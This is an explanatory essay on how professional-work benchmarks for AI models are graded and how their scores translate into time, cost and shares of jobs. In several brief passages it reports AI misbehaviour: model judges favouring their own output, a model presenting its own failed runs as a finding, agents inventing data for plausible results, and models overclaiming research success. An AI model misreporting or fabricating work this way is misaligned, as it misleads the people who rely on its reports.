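Changing the reference model moves every rating. Version 2.1 changed only how Artificial Analysis calculates and anchors the scale, which shifted the scores but largely preserved the ranking. In July, OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,759.6 under version 2. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 has 1,767 under version 2.1, but the scales differ, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure improvement. Ratings from different benchmarks aren't comparable either. Sonnet 5.5 has 1,838 here and 1,811 on AA-Briefcase, which anchors its scale by setting GPT-5.5 at 1,000.

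GDPval-AA ratings have no human baseline. They compare models only with each other, so a rating of 1866 could belong to a model that produces excellent professional work or to the best of a mediocre group. OpenAI's win-or-tie rates, which come from comparisons with human work, suggest that the leading models are much better than mediocre.

The two methods also produce different gaps between models. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons with experts and Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied 67.3 percent. If those were plain win rates against a common opponent, the formula would give a gap of about 175 points. In the GDPval-AA ratings that OpenAI published in July, the gap was 531 points, with GPT-5.5 at 1,493.7 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962.3. Under the formula, a 175-point gap means GPT-5.5 would beat Gemini about 73 percent of the time, and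 a 531-point gap means about 96 percent.

Some of this difference must come from the harnesses and from counting ties as wins, and the judges probably contribute too. Human graders often disagree, which pulls every win rate toward the middle and makes models look closer in quality. If model judges apply the same tastes more consistently, the same difference in quality produces more lopsided results and a larger Elo gap.

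Version 2.1 tries to allow for imperfect judges by using Crowd-BT, a method that adds a number for how reliable the judging is. In the method's standard form, a judge with a reliability of 0.9 reports the true preference 90 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A model with a true 82 percent chance of winning would then win about 76 percent of recorded comparisons. The correction stops random mistakes from shrinking the gaps between models. But Artificial Analysis estimates reliability from earlier GDPval-AA judgments, so a preference that all three judges share would look like reliability.

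### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria against which a judge checks a single work product. The criteria for a lease might include naming both parties and giving the correct deposit. Unlike a pairwise comparison, a rubric can show that every model failed, and where. But work earns no credit for anything the rubric omits. OpenAI's model judge for GDPval combines the two methods by comparing two work products with a rubric at hand.

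How a benchmark combines its criteria into a score matters as much as the criteria themselves. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks, which Artificial Analysis runs as Harvey LAB-AA. Its rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. Three model judges each grade every criterion, and the main score counts only work that meets every criterion. If a model had a 98 percent chance of meeting each of 55 independent criteria, it would meet all of them only 33 percent of the time. At 95 percent per criterion, the figure falls to 6 percent. Real criteria are not independent, because an agent that misreads a contract may fail ten at once, but the example shows that a model whose work is nearly complete can still get a low all-or-nothing score. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often a model misses no more than one or two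 criteria.

An all-or-nothing rule makes sense if every criterion is essential. For example, a lawyer cannot use a contract with the wrong price, even if everything else is right. The rule makes less sense if some criteria cover minor details, because a document that misses one detail then gets the same score as a useless one.

Pairwise comparison can reveal what a rubric lacks. When Harvey had human experts choose between two thorough answers, invented facts were a main reason for rejecting one. The current version of its benchmark therefore gives no credit to work with even one serious hallucination, whatever its rubric score. One model flags statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model reviews each flag and can dismiss it. The check covers the facts of the matter but not citations to statutes and case law, so a memo that relied on an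 invented court decision could pass it, though rubric grading might catch the problem.

A rubric is also limited by what the judge can see. AA-Briefcase's rubric judges receive the submission but not the source files, and are told not to fail a criterion just because they can't check a source. They judge whether a citation is present, specific and well formed. A precise citation could therefore pass even if the cited page gives a different number from the submission, unless the criterion states the right number.

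AA-Briefcase grades accuracy with rubrics and the quality of the analysis and presentation with pairwise comparisons. To combine them, Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into artificial matches between models and calculates one overall Elo rating. The single rating is convenient for ranking, but it doesn't show the rubric results separately.

The same model can appear close to expert level or far from it, depending on how its work is graded. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0 percent of GDPval comparisons. GPT-5.4 also led APEX-Agents, which requires work to meet every criterion, but The Next Web (2026) judged that no model on that benchmark was close to professional reliability. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had compared the state of the art on APEX-Agents to "an intern that gets it right a quarter of the time." The two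 benchmarks also use different tasks, and APEX-Agents scores have since risen a great deal. Still, the two kinds of result are compatible, because a model can beat one expert's version of a document while missing something the client needed if the expert missed it too.

Pairwise comparison is probably the better method for choosing between two strong models, since the judge can notice differences that nobody thought to write down. A rubric that identifies the serious errors is more useful when deciding whether to use a model's work without checking it. Neither method helps much if the judge cannot recognize good work.

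### Judges that favor their own work

Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's model judge matched human graders less well on work from OpenAI's more capable models. They connect this to earlier research showing that language models often favor their own responses. The agreement rate alone can't confirm that explanation, because a judge that scored OpenAI's models too low would reduce agreement just as much as one that scored them too high. OpenAI recommends human graders over its model judge. The judge also has no internet access, can run only Python and handles sounds other than speech poorly, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 items as ungradable.

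Mixing judges from different companies reduces the effect of self-preference but does not remove it. If Claude Opus 5, which judges about a third of all comparisons, wrongly favored Claude models in 9 of every 100 it judged, Claude models would gain about three extra wins per 100 comparisons with other companies' models. Between evenly matched models, those wins would create a gap of about 21 rating points, more than twice the gap between first and third place on GDPval-AA.

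The leaderboard gives mixed evidence on whether judges favor models from their own developers. Nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models, and one of the judges is a Claude model. But OpenAI also has a judge on the panel and no model in the top 15, while Meta and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, hold second and third place without a judge. That pattern would be unlikely if all three judges had a large self-preference. Artificial Analysis tested for self-preference in the Harvey benchmark's panel, which has a different set of judges, and found little.

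Artificial Analysis' version of APEX-Agents judges every criterion with a single model, Gemini 3 Flash at a low reasoning setting, rather than a panel. Using one judge is less risky here than in a pairwise comparison, because checking whether a memo gives the right share price requires little subjective judgment. But a judge much weaker than the agents whose work it checks could still make many mistakes.

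A bias that all the judges share is harder to detect. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all give higher grades to long reports with tidy headings, adding a fourth judge with the same bias won't help, and developers can train their models to produce such reports. The most direct test would be to have professionals grade a sample of the same comparisons, as OpenAI did for its own judge. Artificial Analysis' methodology doesn't include an agreement rate between the GDPval-AA judges and human experts.

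## Converting scores into time, money and shares of a job

To use a win rate in a budget, an employer has to convert it into hours and dollars. This requires assumptions about how people will use the model, including who checks its work and what they do when the work isn't good enough. Converting hours into a share of a job requires further assumptions about how tasks fit together.

### GDPval's savings formulas

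Patwardhan and colleagues compare an expert who works alone with one who tries a model first. Their formulas use four averages over the 220 public items, shown here with the values for GPT-5:

- H, the time an expert takes unaided: 404 minutes
- R, the time an expert takes to review the model's work: 109 minutes
- M, the time the model takes: about 4.5 minutes
- w, the model's win rate against the expert's work: 0.39

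By the crudest comparison, H / M, GPT-5 is 90 times faster than an expert. That figure holds only if nobody reviews the work and every draft is good enough.

In a more realistic scenario, the expert asks the model once and reviews the draft. If it falls short, which happens with probability 1 − w, the expert does the whole task by hand:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, that is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert saves about 44 minutes on a 404-minute task, a speed-up of 404 / 360 = 1.12.

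The expert could instead keep requesting drafts until one is good enough. This takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes, and the speed-up is 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this calculation understates the speed-up, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and get faster at reviewing. But it also overstates the speed-up, because the model can't complete some items however often the expert asks.

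The same calculation applies to cost. On average, the expert's time costs $361 per task, a review costs $86 and GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. Trying the model once lowers the expected cost by a factor of 1.18, to about $307.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost improvement, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
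| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 |

Without review, the models come out in exactly the wrong order. GPT-4o looks best because it produces bad drafts very quickly.

### The break-even win rate

Trying the model once saves time if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H, which simplifies to:

w > (M + R) / H

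For GPT-5, the threshold is 113.5 / 404, or about 28 percent. It is the same for repeated tries and slightly lower for the faster models. In the table, o4-mini scores 29.1 percent, just above the threshold, and saves almost nothing. GPT-4o is far below it, and an expert would take about an hour longer with that model than without it.

Reviewing a GDPval item takes about a quarter as long as doing it, so a model can save time even with a low success rate. If a task instead takes 20 minutes to do and 15 to check, the model has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to save any time, even if it answers instantly.

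Newer models score well above 28 percent. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons. With GPT-5's values for everything else, the speed-up for one try would be 404 / (113.5 + 0.151 × 404), or about 2.3. This figure is illustrative, because OpenAI has not published review times for GPT-5.5 and the model may take longer than GPT-5 did. OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as experts, which means it could take up to 37 minutes per task. If M were 37 minutes, the speed-up for GPT-5.5 would be just under 2.

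Counting ties as successes also raises the estimated speedup. GPT-5.2 won 49.8 percent of its comparisons and tied another 21.1 percent. At 37 minutes per task, it would speed up the work by a factor of 1.5 if ties count and 1.2 if they don't. Counting them is reasonable here, because a draft as good as the expert's is presumably good enough to use.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that even if every GPT-5 draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all could work at most H / (M + R), or 3.56 times, faster. On the illustrative figures, GPT-5.5 is nearly two-thirds of the way to that limit, so better drafts alone can't add much more. Larger savings would require reviewing drafts faster or skipping some reviews.

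### What the savings formulas assume

The one-try formula has at least five assumptions built in:

- A draft that loses to the expert's is useless, and the expert starts again from nothing.
- The experts' estimates of their own hours are right.
- Review takes the same time however good the model is.
- The reviewer catches every error.
- A catastrophic mistake costs no more than any other failure.

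The first assumption makes GPT-5 look worse than it was. Many of its losing drafts were usable, and only about 18 percent of all its work was unfit for use or worse. If experts redid only that work, the speed-up would be about 2.2. Lijo concludes that the published data can only place the speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56, with the exact value depending on how much work it takes to fix a failed draft.

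H is uncertain because it comes from the experts' own estimates, whereas OpenAI recorded R with monitoring software. Snorkel AI later added its own time annotations to the public items, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the median of those annotations as 2.34 hours, compared with five for OpenAI's. If the 404-minute average were too high by the same proportion, H would be about 189 minutes and the break-even win rate would be 60 percent. GPT-5 would then have slowed experts down, and GPT-5.5 would speed them up by a factor of about 1.3. However, R may also be too high, because graders had to learn an unfamiliar assignment and read two work products, while someone checking a draft for their own project would do neither.

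Averages can also hide the fact that using a model would waste time. Models won less often on longer items, which take the longest to redo. Suppose half the items take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins on 58 percent of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins on 20 percent. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 percent, but the expected time with GPT-5 is 418 minutes, which is longer than the 404 minutes the work takes without it.

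Review time should fall as AI models improve, because a sensible worker checks a reliable source less. The saving is modest in Lijo's mathematical model. If finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, a tenfold drop in the error rate saves about 12 minutes of checking. If the worker knows the error rate and weighs checking time against the harm from mistakes, the same share of accepted drafts will contain mistakes as before. A better AI model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it becomes so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile.

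Workers who think a model is better than it is will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief. One figure was wrong in 30 percent of the drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained an error. Anyone who recorded only time would think the reviewer was more efficient when it was given the false rate. The experiment used one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but people under deadline are also tempted to skip checks.

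Just under 2 percent of GPT-5's work contained catastrophic mistakes. If reviewers missed one in ten of them, about one task in 550 would end in catastrophe. At $54 saved per task, 550 tasks save about $30,000, and a single wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that. Experts working alone also make such mistakes, though at an unknown rate.

### Adding tasks up into a job

The usual way to get from tasks to an occupation is a weighted average. If t is a task's weight and s is its score, then:

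occupation score = sum of (t × s) / sum of t

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes the version that Anthropic applies to its usage data. In that version, t is the share of working time a task takes, which is estimated rather than measured, and the score gives more weight to automated use of Claude than to use that assists a person. Lee and colleagues don't use measured hours either. They weight tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, so a task rated 4.5 counts one and a half times as much as a task rated 3.0, even if workers do the first once a year and the second all day.

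Good time shares would let researchers calculate how much a task-level speed-up shortens a whole job. The analysts, consultants and lawyers whom Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent 47 percent of their time on core professional activities. If a model made all of that work 2.3 times faster and changed nothing else, 100 hours of work would take 53 + 47 / 2.3, or about 73 hours. Even if the core work took no time, 53 hours would remain.

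An occupation score is easy to misread as the chance of losing a job. Early exposure scores estimated which tasks a language model could speed up, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2023 *B&T Magazine* headline, "OpenAI reckons ChatGPT can almost definitely make you redundant."

### When one task holds up the rest

A weighted average treats tasks as separate, so an agent that completes nine-tenths of them by weight is counted as having done nine-tenths of the work. This is roughly right for a clerk who handles unrelated requests, but wrong for a report whose conclusions depend on its analysis, which in turn depends on its data.

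If an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 90 percent of the time, its average score across the steps is 90 percent. But if one wrong step spoils the result and failures are independent, the agent completes the whole job only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 95 percent per step it would complete about 60 percent of jobs, and at 99 percent about 90 percent. Failures that tend to occur together spoil fewer jobs. If the agent got every step wrong on one job in ten and every step right on the others, it would complete 90 percent of jobs.

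*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around this kind of dependence. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A firm could form what the paper calls a chain by having AI do the middle three steps in a row, with a person checking only the report. This saves two checks, but an error in any of the three steps can ruin the report.

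Whether a chain is worthwhile depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose each step of the earlier ten-step job takes a person an hour, a check takes 15 minutes, and the AI's own time is negligible. A person redoes whatever fails, so if the only check is at the end, a failure means redoing the entire job.

| Success rate per step | Human time, checking every step | Human time, checking only the end |
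|---|---|---|
| 90% | 210 minutes | 406 minutes |
| 95% | 180 minutes | 256 minutes |
| 99% | 156 minutes | 72 minutes |

Up to a success rate of about 97 percent, the firm should check every step, and better AI saves relatively little time. Above that rate, it should check only the end, and the time needed drops quickly. Demirer and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where improvements in AI may have little effect until a firm reorganizes its work around them.

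The model also explains why two jobs with the same exposure score can benefit differently. If AI can do three consecutive steps out of five, one check is enough, but if it can do only the first, third and fifth, a person has to check each of them. A firm may even give AI a step that a person would do better, because giving it to a person would break the chain and add another check.

Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the last step takes the same effort however many steps come before it. This assumption is doubtful for many professions. An auditor who sees only a finished report can't easily tell whether the AI used last year's data, so properly checking a long series of steps may mean redoing many of them.

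The test of the model combined human exposure labels from Eloundou and colleagues with Anthropic's usage data. O*NET doesn't record the order in which workers do tasks, so the order came from business processes documented by practitioners and, separately, from a language model that put each occupation's tasks in sequence. In both datasets, the steps people do with AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were more likely to involve AI when neighboring steps did too. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those where the exposed steps were scattered used AI for less of the work. These correlations fit the theory but don't show that firms were trying to reduce the number of checks.

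### The economic arguments

Labor economists, notably David Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, have long used models that treat tasks as separate and assign each one to whichever worker or machine can do it more cheaply. These models suit the available data, since O*NET lists tasks but not their order. They don't have to simply add the tasks up, and economists usually combine them with a formula in which a shortage of one task can limit the value of the others. The model by Demirer and colleagues differs more narrowly, in that giving one step to AI changes the cost of giving it the next.

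The best argument for adding up tasks across workers is that employers can regroup them. Suppose three paralegals each spend a third of their time on document review, and an AI system takes it over. Two people could then do the remaining work, so one paralegal could lose their job even though AI can't do most of it.

The opposing argument draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, in which poor work on one task reduces the value of all the others. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied it to automation in 2026, in a model where workers spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. Adding up tasks would then overstate how many workers AI replaces, because the remaining tasks still need people and may become more valuable. Regrouping tasks also creates extra work, since someone has to explain a half-finished case to whoever takes it over. The cost of separating tasks is central to a 2026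 model by Luis Garicano and colleagues.

Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. AI can take over the steps that require special training, so one person can do a wider range of tasks for the same pay. But it can also make handovers between workers easier, which favors narrower jobs.

Dependence between tasks can therefore make an added-up score too high, if there is a bottleneck, or too low, if a chain absorbs extra steps. Bottlenecks probably matter more in the first few years, while job descriptions stay the same. Over a longer period, employers can regroup the work, and adding up tasks becomes a better guide to how much human labor they need. Even then, the total doesn't predict employment, since clients might buy more legal work if it gets cheaper.

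### Claims that went further

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people could misuse GDPval to make premature claims about job replacement or to pick out roles for automation without context. They state that the results are not meant to inform or justify decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay.

Some public claims far exceed the GDPval paper's estimates of savings. OpenAI's launch announcement said that leading models could do GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. Those figures count only the model's running time and usage fees, as The Decoder reported. The Marketing AI Institute used "100X Faster and 100X Cheaper" as a heading. When one expert review and any necessary rework are included, the paper's estimates for GPT-5 are 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. A later conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues mentions savings only for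 models combined with expert review.

OpenAI made a bigger claim in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) reported that the company said the model likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." EconoTimes (2026) noted that the announcement included no GDPval score. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model met this definition, because GDPval tests self-contained tasks in 44 occupations, while the definition covers most valuable work, done autonomously. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that two months later, none of six leading models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

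## Comparing benchmark scores with performance on real work

Epoch's tests are closer to real work than most benchmarks. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand, to the standard they expect of each other. Epoch published two of these Epoch Automation Reports, one in October 2026 and one in November 2026.

### One employer's tasks

The October report covered six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context as a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

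In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65 percent of the rubric items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch could safely hand over a task only if a model scored 100 percent. No model met that standard on any task, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. Employees' first drafts also get sent back, so a failed attempt does not prove that a model is worse than a new hire.

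In two tasks, the models could do the technical work but misjudged what the results meant or what a reader needed. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could process, too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. In the other, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

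Averaging scores across rubric items partly hides such problems, because easy items also count. A model can earn many of the points for a research plan by suggesting promising directions, without designing an experiment that anyone could run. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with these tasks.

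Hong's November report covered six models, including newer versions of the two leaders, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's index score as 174, a record at the time.

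| Model | Report | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Close to Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | About 82% |

If the tasks in the two reports were comparable, OpenAI's model gained several index points in a month but got no better at Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's improved a lot on both. Some of this may be noise. Suppose a model's score on a single task typically varies by 20 points between attempts. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of an average would be about six points, and the standard error of a gap between two models would be about 8.5. A 17-point gap would be twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

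Two models can also reach the same index score in different ways. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports earlier scores that put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. An employer with no use for advanced mathematics would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking.

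Benchmarks of professional work give mixed predictions as well. GDPx ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2, the reverse of Epoch's result, although Kan and colleagues also call Astra bad at software engineering. GDPval-AA fits Epoch's result better, with Fable 5.2 in sixth place and no OpenAI model in the top 15. Because these two benchmarks disagree, they provide little evidence about which kind of benchmark predicts better.

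When analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Builders of model judges worry about the same bias.

Epoch found something similar in a separate test of AI research. In InnovationEval, models try to invent a machine-learning technique that matches the gains from a recent human-written paper they have never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempts achieved 15 percent of the gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. They subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." The test compared models against only one paper, so it is a case study rather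 than a general measure of research ability.

Epoch's selection of tasks also makes its main result slightly understate what AI can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always be tasks that models fail. The sample is also small and comes from one research organization with high standards for charts and prose. The reports are good evidence about whether Epoch could replace its staff with AI, but weaker evidence about other workplaces, such as an insurance office.

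### Twelve accountants

Mercor's results suggest the opposite. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 accountants complete simplified versions of four tasks from APEX-Accounting, a Mercor benchmark. Each task was a month-end close, in which a company settles its accounts for the month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

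The accountants averaged about 37 percent, and their individual attempts scored from zero to about 90 percent. Most attempts took 30 minutes to three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Other leading models also scored at or near 100 percent. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but perfect scores by the models alone left no room for improvement, so the study compares the models with accountants working without AI.

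GPT-4o scored close to zero on these tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the average accountant's score in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69 percent. Some cheaper and open-weight models still score below the accountants.

Barton calls the participants junior, but all were certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience. If accountants like these got nearly two-thirds of a month-end close wrong at work, many companies could not produce accounts, so the low scores must reflect the test as well as the participants' ability.

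Mercor's account of the tasks mostly explains the result. The tasks were originally meant to defeat AI models, so they contain realistic requirements that are hard to spot and build on one another. Overlooking one number early on can ruin most of the table. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked for the company, whereas someone who closes the same books every month knows where the unusual items are. The task writers expected junior accountants to average only 30 percent and mid-level ones 55 percent, so 37 percent is a slightly good result by their expectations.

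Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each rubric criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the median US wage, a 49-fold difference. Part of this difference comes from the accountants' low accuracy. Had they met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times as much as Claude. The comparison also leaves out the cost of having someone check Claude's tables. A check would have found no errors on these four tasks, but a company could not have known that in advance.

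Twelve people and four tasks are enough to show a gap this wide on these tasks, but too few to estimate how accountants in general would do or how the gap varies between kinds of accounting. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. Barton uses the study to argue that benchmarks must now move on to work that people could not do at all, or only at prohibitive cost. Building such tasks can take many experts tens of hours, and Mercor would benefit because it supplies experts. However, Mercor states plainly that the study does not show that accountants are replaceable, and Barton quotes a task author who attributes the results to the test's conditions and scoring.

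### How both results can be true

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Mercor tested work with clear instructions and answers that are either right or wrong, which Epoch also found to be the kind models do best. Models can easily do a careful search through hundreds of figures that a person would find tedious. The accounting tasks did not involve questioning a client or writing a report for an impatient reader. Epoch's tasks included deciding which finding mattered and what to leave out of a chart, and those were the decisions that models got wrong.

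The studies also use different standards of success. Mercor compared models with people who took the same test, while Epoch compared them with what an employer would accept. A model can easily outscore the people and still fall short of the employer's standard, especially if the test puts people at a disadvantage. All the accountants would also have failed at Epoch's threshold of 100 percent.

The same caution applies to GDPval's win rates, which also compare models with people.

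### Work that clients paid for

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, each with the original brief and files and the work that a freelancer delivered. People compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

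At launch, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent), and GPT-5 passed four (1.7 percent). These agents are now more than a year old, so their 2025 scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. However, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported in June that agents still rarely met professional standards on one of Scale AI's benchmarks.

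The old scores are still useful for comparing tests, because GPT-5 took several of them:

| Test | GPT-5's result | What it had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's accounting tasks | About 69% | A table of correct figures (accountants averaged 37%) |
| GDPval | Won or tied 38.8% of comparisons | An experienced professional's version |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% of projects accepted | Work good enough for a paying client |

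The same model looks far better than a professional, somewhat worse than one, or nearly useless, depending on the row of the table. Much of the spread comes from differences in the work. The freelance projects include a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modeling, which models of 2025 handled badly, while GDPval's items are mostly office documents. The acceptance rule also matters, because one serious flaw is enough to fail a freelance project but doesn't necessarily lose a GDPval comparison. Predicting GPT-5's success with a new kind of client would have required knowing which row the client's work resembled.

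### How people and agents do the same task

A benchmark score describes the finished file, not how the agent produced it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied that process by recording people and agents as they did the same 16 tasks.

The researchers selected 2,131 computer-based tasks from 287 occupations in O*NET and identified five skills that many of them share: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They then chose or wrote tasks for each skill, such as checking attendance data or designing a company's landing page. They estimate that the five skills are relevant to 71.9 percent of the daily work in those occupations. That figure shows how widely people use the skills, but tasks such as designing a logo or a landing page don't represent all design work.

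Three freelancers did each task, using any software they liked, which gave 48 human recordings. Another 64 recordings came from four agent set-ups that did each task once: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source harness OpenHands with two different models. Human recordings averaged 981 actions, even after the researchers merged repeated keystrokes and scrolling, while agent recordings averaged about 34. The gap is partly due to how actions are counted, since an agent can write a whole file in one action.

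To make the recordings comparable, the researchers converted each one into a list of steps:

1. Software split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, such as when someone switched from a browser to a spreadsheet.
2. A language model merged neighboring pieces that served the same purpose. For example, adjusting columns and adding borders became a single formatting step.
3. The model described the goal of each step and grouped small steps under larger ones.
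4. The model matched human steps to agent steps, and people corrected the matches.

The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual work such as design, which people did by using menus and looking at the screen. Writing a program makes sense for a table of attendance records but less sense for a logo, because an agent that cannot see the logo well cannot tell when it looks bad.

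The agents took 3 to 12 percent as long as people and cost 4 to 10 percent as much, but their work was worse. Some agents made up data to produce a plausible result. Others could not read a file the user had supplied and searched for a different one instead. A grader who saw only the finished spreadsheet might not notice these problems, especially if the rubric checked that a figure was present but not where it came from.

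Employers may find the results on the freelancers' own use of AI the most useful. The freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of their activities. They worked 24.3 percent faster when AI helped with steps in their usual process, but 17.7 percent slower when they had AI do the work for them, largely because they had to check and debug its output. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the freelancers chose their own tools, and those who handed over a whole task may have been the ones who found it hardest.

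These results come from 2025 agents, two of which ran on models as old as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models would surely do better on many of the 16 tasks, but one problem seems to have persisted. Astra misread its own faulty experiment, and a reader would have to inspect the process to discover that the finding was false.

### Benchmark gains and business use

If benchmark scores reflect usefulness, businesses should use a model more where it has improved most. Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, economic researchers at OpenAI, tested this in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2, 2026). They studied users of ChatGPT's two business plans around the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September.

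Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests per active user grew 3.5-fold for OpenAI's most capable reasoning models and 1.4-fold for all models, so the most capable models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. That share tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had made larger gains on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

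A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12 percent of the variation in growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, the correlation could also be a coincidence. If the departments were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but do not capture everything that drives it.

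Even a firm correlation would not establish its cause. If earlier models had been weak at sales work, sales would have had more room to improve on GDPval. It would probably also have started with a low share of use, and low shares grow quickly in proportional terms. A department's share doubles when it rises from 4 to 8 percent but grows only by half when it rises from 40 to 60 percent, although the second increase is five times as large in percentage points. The two measures could therefore rise together even if nobody in sales had noticed that the new model was better.

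A department may send more requests because the model does good work, or because staff need three tries to get a usable answer. To connect GDPval scores with performance at work, someone would need to trace a sample of these requests to the finished documents and see what clients or managers did with them.

### Why high scores have had small economic effects

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, find that AI has so far had small effects on productivity across the economy and small, mixed effects on jobs. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover models released that autumn. Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap between these small effects and the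 benchmark scores, and the studies above help to distinguish between them.

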